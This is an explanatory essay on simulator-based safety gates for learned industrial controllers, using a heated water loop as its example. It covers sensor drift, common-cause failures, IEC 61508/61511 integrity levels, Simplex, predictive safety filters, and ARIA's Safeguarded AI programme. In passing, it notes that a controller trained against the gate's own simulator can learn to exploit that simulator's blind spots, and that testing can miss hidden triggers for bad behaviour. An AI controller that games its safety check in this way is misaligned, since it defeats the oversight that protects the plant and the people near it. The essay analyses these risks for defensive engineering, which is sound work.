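| A change between check and action | The pump trips just after the gate approves full heater power | An interlock on the water flow |
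| An error that controller and simulator share | Both learned from records that stop at 72°C, and the controller proposes 78°C | A check that doesn't depend on those records |

Ordinary validation measures prediction error directly, and a statistical margin can limit the harm from it. Problems such as a faulty sensor or stuck valve are harder to test for because they may never have occurred while engineers were collecting data. Even the perfect twin in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated acetone plant kept existing faults active throughout each 30-minute rollout but introduced no new ones.

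Rechecking an action just before it starts catches some changes in the plant, but each heater setting then runs for five minutes, and the pump can trip at any point during that time.

### When the sensor is wrong

A sensor fault affects every rollout that starts from its readings. In one fault that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The plant normally runs at 3.0 bar, so the controller lets the pressure build toward a true pressure of 4.2 bar, where the sensor would read 3.0. At 4.0 bar, an interlock stops the heating and opens the vents, because the interlocks in this benchmark read the true simulated pressure. If the interlock relied on the faulty sensor, it would act only at a true pressure of 5.2 bar.

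A gate that relied on the faulty sensor would be wrong by the same amount. If the true pressure were 4.2 bar, the gate would start its rollout from 3.0 bar and might approve an action that adds 0.5 bar, because the predicted 3.5 bar looks safe.

A sudden jump of 1.2 bar would probably show up as a gap between predicted and measured pressure. Slow drift is much harder to notice, because the gate starts each new rollout from the latest reading. Suppose the water-loop sensor reads 0.01°C lower each hour. An hour-long prediction starts from the drifted reading, so drift adds only 0.01°C to the gap between the prediction and the next reading, far less than the normal prediction error. After three weeks the sensor reads 5°C too low. The controller still holds the reading at 70°C, so the water is at 75°C, and a proposal with a predicted peak of 76°C would heat the water to 81°C.

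In a trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute, AI agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and could request changes within fixed limits, according to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the AI models identified the fault. The bad readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, but no alarm went off. The trial is evidence that agents can miss this kind of fault, but we can't use it to estimate how often a simulator gate would, because the magazine doesn't mention a gate or give the number of models.

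RISE is working on adding context to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it is and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. The added context would help an agent recognise an implausible reading, but a drifting sensor can stay within the plausible range for weeks. Detecting the drift requires an independent measurement, such as weighing a few boards.

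Saad Saoud's smart-building test seems to contradict the kiln trial, because even eight times the normal drift barely changed the outcomes. Another experiment combined up to four times the normal drift with up to 20% missing readings. None of the 48 combinations of controller and conditions crossed the thresholds Saad Saoud had set in advance for a material difference.

But the simulated sensors drifted randomly, upwards as often as downwards, so the errors could cancel out. Saad Saoud did not test a constant bias and notes that it may do more damage, because it can keep pushing readings across the threshold in the same direction. A gate that enforces a hard limit is vulnerable to this kind of error.

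### When several checks share a mistake

Extra checks help little if they all depend on the same simulation. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) built a system in which a language model turns an operator's request into settings for four simulated lines that sort surgical instruments. A digital twin runs the candidate plans, further checks examine the results, and a person makes the decision. Ko and Lin warn that if later checks share biased simulation results, several of them may accept the same false evidence. They had no physical line to compare with the twin, so they did not measure this risk.

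Their tests include a small example of how it can happen. In one request, a line was supposed to give priority to instruments other than scissors, but the system translated this into first come, first served. The twin simulated the wrong rule correctly, and its results showed no deviation from the priority rule. A throughput check later rejected the plan, but only because the line was too slow.

The number of successful checks can also overstate the evidence. All four test records that reached the final human review passed it, but two shared a simulation run, so the four records came from only three runs.

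A controller trained in the gate's own simulator isn't trained to avoid the hazardous actions that the simulator misses. Suppose the simulator misses 5% of the hazardous actions that an untrained controller would propose. If engineers penalise every predicted violation during training, the controller could learn to avoid the other 95%. It would still propose the 5% that the simulator misses, and the gate would approve all of them.

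Hazardous proposals would then be rarer, at one in 200,000, but the gate would miss every one, so removing it would not change the risk. An engineer who multiplied one in 200,000 by the original 5% miss rate would count the gate's protection twice and underestimate the risk by a factor of 20. The true risk could be higher still if the controller has learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The miss rate therefore has to be measured on hazardous proposals from the controller that the gate will supervise.

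### An illustrative annual rate

The number of harmful events a year is easy to write down. If N is the number of decisions, h the share of proposals that are hazardous and m the share of hazardous proposals that the gate misses, the expected number is

N × h × m

The figures here are illustrative. A controller that proposes an action every five minutes makes 105,120 proposals a year. If one in 10,000 is hazardous, that is about 10.5 hazardous proposals a year. A gate that misses 5% of them lets through 0.53 a year, or about one harmful event every two years.

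Now add an interlock that cuts the heater whatever the gate has decided, and suppose that it fails one time in 100. If its failures are unrelated to the gate's, the rate falls to about 0.005 a year, or one event in 190 years. But some conditions may defeat both. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. If c is the share of missed cases that also defeat the interlock, and q is its probability of failing in the others, the rate is

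N × h × m × (c + (1 − c) × q)

With c = 10%, this gives about 0.057 events a year, or one in 17 years. That rate is much lower than with the gate alone, but eleven times as high as with an independent interlock.

| Case | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| Gate alone | 0.53 |
| Gate with an independent interlock | 0.005 |
| Gate with an interlock, 10% common-cause failures | 0.057 |
| The same, with q reduced from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.053 |
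| The same as the 10% case, with c halved to 5% | 0.031 |
| The same as the 10% case, with m halved to 2.5% | 0.029 |

Common-cause failures account for 92% of the risk in the 10% case, so a better interlock hardly helps. Halving the gate's miss rate helps more if c stays at 10%, as the last row assumes. But better training data might remove only ordinary prediction errors, which the interlock would have caught anyway. Common-cause cases would then make up 20% of the remaining misses, and the overall rate would fall only from 0.057 to 0.055.

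Of the protections, c therefore has the largest effect on the result. The final rate is also proportional to the hazard share h, so if h is ten times higher than expected, the final rate is too. The hazard share can also change whenever the controller learns.

The hardest input to measure is c, because it concerns cases in which the gate has already failed. To show with 95% confidence that c is below 10%, a team would need 29 missed hazards, with the interlock working in all of them. At 0.53 missed hazards a year, that would take 55 years. Showing that m is below 5% would take 59 hazardous proposals without a miss, or about five and a half years. The team would also need a way to tell which blocked proposals were really hazardous.

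Engineers can get results sooner by biasing a sensor or jamming a valve on a test rig and checking which protections fail. This works only for the common causes they think of.

A single shared sensor can make c large. Suppose that the temperature sensor reads far too low for 1% of the year and that the gate misses every hazardous proposal during that time. The total is then 0.11 harmful events a year if the interlock uses the same sensor, and about 0.006 if it has its own. Even the higher figure may be too low, because a controller that gets low readings will tend to propose more heat.

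### What safety standards allow an owner to claim

Process engineers have long had rules for calculations like this. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. Both grade a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are:

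| Level | Average probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The illustrative interlock lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Engineers can estimate its failure probability from the dangerous failure rate λ of its parts and the time T between tests. If a hidden fault can begin at any moment, it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the interlock is out of action about λT/2 of the time. With one such fault in 50 years and a test every year, the failure probability is about 1 in 100.

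A simulator gate doesn't fit this method well. A valve sticks at an unpredictable moment, but a deterministic simulator repeats the same false approval whenever the same state and proposal recur. The standards classify such errors as systematic failures and control them mainly through requirements on how engineers specify, develop and test a system, because a failure rate for worn parts doesn't cover design mistakes.

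IEC 61511 also lets an owner claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection that runs in the ordinary control system, unless engineers develop that protection to the standard's requirements for safety systems. The illustrative gate misses one hazard in 20, but under this rule the owner would have to assume it misses at least one in 10. That would double the calculated rate for the gate alone to about 1.05 harmful events a year. To claim a larger reduction, the developers would have to meet the requirements of a SIL, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

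Even the tenfold credit requires the gate to be independent of the failure it guards against. That independence would be hard to argue for a simulator trained on the same records as the controller.

IEC 61511 requires engineers to assess common-cause failures between protection layers, and between those layers and the control system. If a sensor's failure could both create a hazard and disable the protection against it, engineers may use that sensor for both control and safety only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For duplicated equipment, IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating the share of failures that have a common cause, usually between 1 and 10% for sensors and valves. The illustrative 10% is at the top of that range, but the method was designed for hardware, so it doesn't justify using the same range for a learned simulator and an interlock.

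An independent safeguard also needs independent equipment to carry out its commands. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the pressure controller and the high-pressure interlock use the same hydrogen vent valve. One fault restricts the valve to 20% of its normal opening, so it can't open fully even when the interlock correctly commands it to. The plant also has a separate blowdown valve, which gives the gas another way out.

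### A backup simple enough to trust

Owners can also choose designs that rely less on the simulator. Lui Sha described one such design, Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the plant most of the time, and a simple, thoroughly analysed controller stands by. A decision rule monitors the plant's state and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the plant within its limits. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls have a backup based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

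In the water loop, the simple controller is the gate's usual fallback: heater off, pump at full speed. The decision rule has to allow for the heat stored in the heater's metal. Let T be the temperature of the water and M that of the metal, and suppose that the water can store ten times as much heat as the metal. With the heater off, the two settle at a common temperature

E = (10T + M) / 11

If the metal is hotter than the water, the water warms towards E but never passes it, and heat losses only make the water cooler. So if E is at most 80°C, the simple controller can keep the loop within its limit. With water at 75°C and metal at 130°C, E is exactly 80°C, so the heater has to go off at once, although the water is still 5°C below the limit.

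Each kilowatt of heater power raises E by at most 0.1°C a minute. A proposal to run the heater at P kilowatts for five minutes is therefore safe if

E + 0.5P ≤ 80

When E is 70°C, the rule allows up to 20 kW, so it would rarely interfere in normal operation. At 77°C it allows 6 kW.

This rule uses no learned simulator and no horizon. A learned simulator can still help the complex controller save energy, and if the simulator makes a mistake, the rule limits the damage. But the rule depends on accurate sensors, a heater that turns off when commanded, and a pump that keeps running. If the pump stops, the small amount of water around the hot metal can boil even though E is below 80°C. The simple controller therefore needs protection against pump failure, perhaps a backup pump with its own power supply.

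The method also needs a simple controller that can rescue the plant from a useful range of states. Switching off is safe for many heaters but not for an aircraft in flight, and some chemical reactors need active cooling long after the feed stops. If the simple controller can rescue the plant from only a very small range of states, it will run the plant most of the time.

### Plans that must end in a safe state

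A predictive safety filter keeps a simulator in the loop but adds a condition on how every plan ends. Wabersich and Zeilinger developed this approach in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2021). Before any action runs, the filter searches for a complete plan that meets three conditions:

- The first action is as close as possible to the controller's proposal.
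- The predicted states stay within the limits throughout the plan.
- The plan ends in a set of states from which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

The filter runs only the first action, stores the rest of the plan and searches again at the next decision. If it finds no new plan, or the computer runs out of time, it follows the stored one. When the stored plan ends, the known controller takes over. As long as the model's error stays within the allowance built into the filter, the plant can always reach safety.

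Suppose E is 77°C and the learned controller proposes 10 kW. An ordinary gate would reject the proposal because E could reach 82°C. The filter instead reduces the power to 6 kW for five minutes, then turns the heater off. If the predicted E could be 0.25°C too low, the filter lowers the limit on E by that amount and allows 5.5 kW.

This prevents harm after the horizon. The simulator needs to be accurate only until the plan reaches a state that engineers have already analysed.

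A more detailed model lets the filter approve more actions, but the model can also be wrong in more ways. A model that includes the building's demand for heat on a cold day would predict that 10 kW only holds E at 77°C, so the filter would approve it. If the building's valves then closed unexpectedly, the loop would gain the full 5°C. A cautious designer would count on only the demand that is certain to continue, and accept that the filter will sometimes reduce the power needlessly.

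The learned robot filters can rely on an escape that exists only in their world model. A predictive safety filter can instead use safe final states and a known controller that engineers derived from separate physical analysis. But neither this filter nor Simplex can correct a wrong estimate of the starting state, so both still need independent sensors.

### The case for a guarantee from a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would give a model a much larger role. They argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, produced by three components:

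- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate might prove that a violation is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability. Where neither is feasible, the paper would allow an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

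The heater rule is a small example in which the world model is two stores of heat, the specification is a water temperature of at most 80°C, and a few lines of algebra serve as the verifier. A rollout checks one starting state and one sequence of actions, but the algebra covers every combination of water temperature, metal temperature and heater power, including a peak at any future time. Even a controller that submits thousands of proposals can't find an exception within the model.

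Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such assurance. If an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only if conditions stay the same. Other drivers might behave more aggressively once they get used to the car. Testers can also miss a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and attackers have a strong incentive to keep looking for one.

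They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. This is good evidence that sound models can make equipment much safer. But a bridge has a limited job and well-known loads, and its designers also rely on generous safety factors and regular inspection.

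### A proof about the wrong plant

The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model omits pump failure and the pump stops, the water boils even though the heater proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the possible harm. That is the right requirement, but the verifier can't establish that a model meets it. The verifier can check what follows from the model's equations, but someone still has to compare those equations with the plant.

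So the problem with testing the controller recurs earlier, when engineers test the simulator. The paper warns that any empirical evaluation depends on strong assumptions, such as test conditions that resemble the conditions of use. Engineers who validate a world model against plant records rely on the same assumption. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "sound abstractions of physical laws" among the possible foundations for such guarantees but says they "remain challenging to construct". A sound abstraction is a simplified model that includes everything the real system could do, so anything safe in the model is also safe in reality.

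One reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that the guarantee can rest on a set of world models instead of a single one, and can allow for uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. In the water loop, engineers might know only that the water stores between eight and twelve times as much heat as the metal. With water at 75°C and metal at 130°C, E would then lie between 79.2 and 81.1°C. A verifier that must cover the whole range would classify this state as unsafe, although the original rule narrowly allowed it. This approach handles uncertain numbers well, but if the pump starts to draw in vapour above 76°C and no model in the set includes this effect, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

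Redundancy is another possible defence. The paper notes that if two components each fail at most one time in n, and their failures are independent, both fail at once at most one time in n². Its examples include detecting objects with different kinds of sensor, such as radar and cameras, and detecting malicious inputs with an ensemble of models. Different sensors are the better example, because models trained on the same data can easily make the same error.

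Engineers can also keep testing the model while the system runs. Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), plans to do this. The programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), describes run-time monitoring that would check whether new observations agree with the mathematical model. Like the drift detector in OpenTwin, this monitoring would detect only changes that already affect the measurements, and it could miss a sensor that drifts slowly.

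The most convincing reply is that a proof makes its assumptions easier to examine. Every safety claim depends on assumptions, but those behind a neural network's test score are often hidden in its data. Ammann expects that as verification grows, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and will need to audit them carefully. An engineer can read the two-store heat model and notice that pump failure is missing, but nobody could find that omission by reading the weights of a simulator with a hundred output variables. This favours models built from physical equations, or learned components with a proven limit on their error, over a learned simulator whose only evidence is a low average error.

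### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Safeguarded AI set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The programme has since changed direction.

In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had stopped choosing teams to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple had come to expect that general AI models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. Ammann's thesis redirects £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and shifts the emphasis to making society more resilient. Ammann now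 directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become its technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. In the November announcement, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because it needs results sooner and information technology gives faster feedback. The choice also makes the world model less of a problem, because engineers can verify the same code that later runs, although the hardware or the tools that translate the code can still introduce faults. Engineers can't verify a boiler this way because its pipes and valves change with use.

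ARIA still plans for the programme's applications to include physical control as well as software, and Ammann lists balancing electricity grids among the possible uses. As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all its funding for tools but had money left to allocate for applications. The work is due to end in late 2027.
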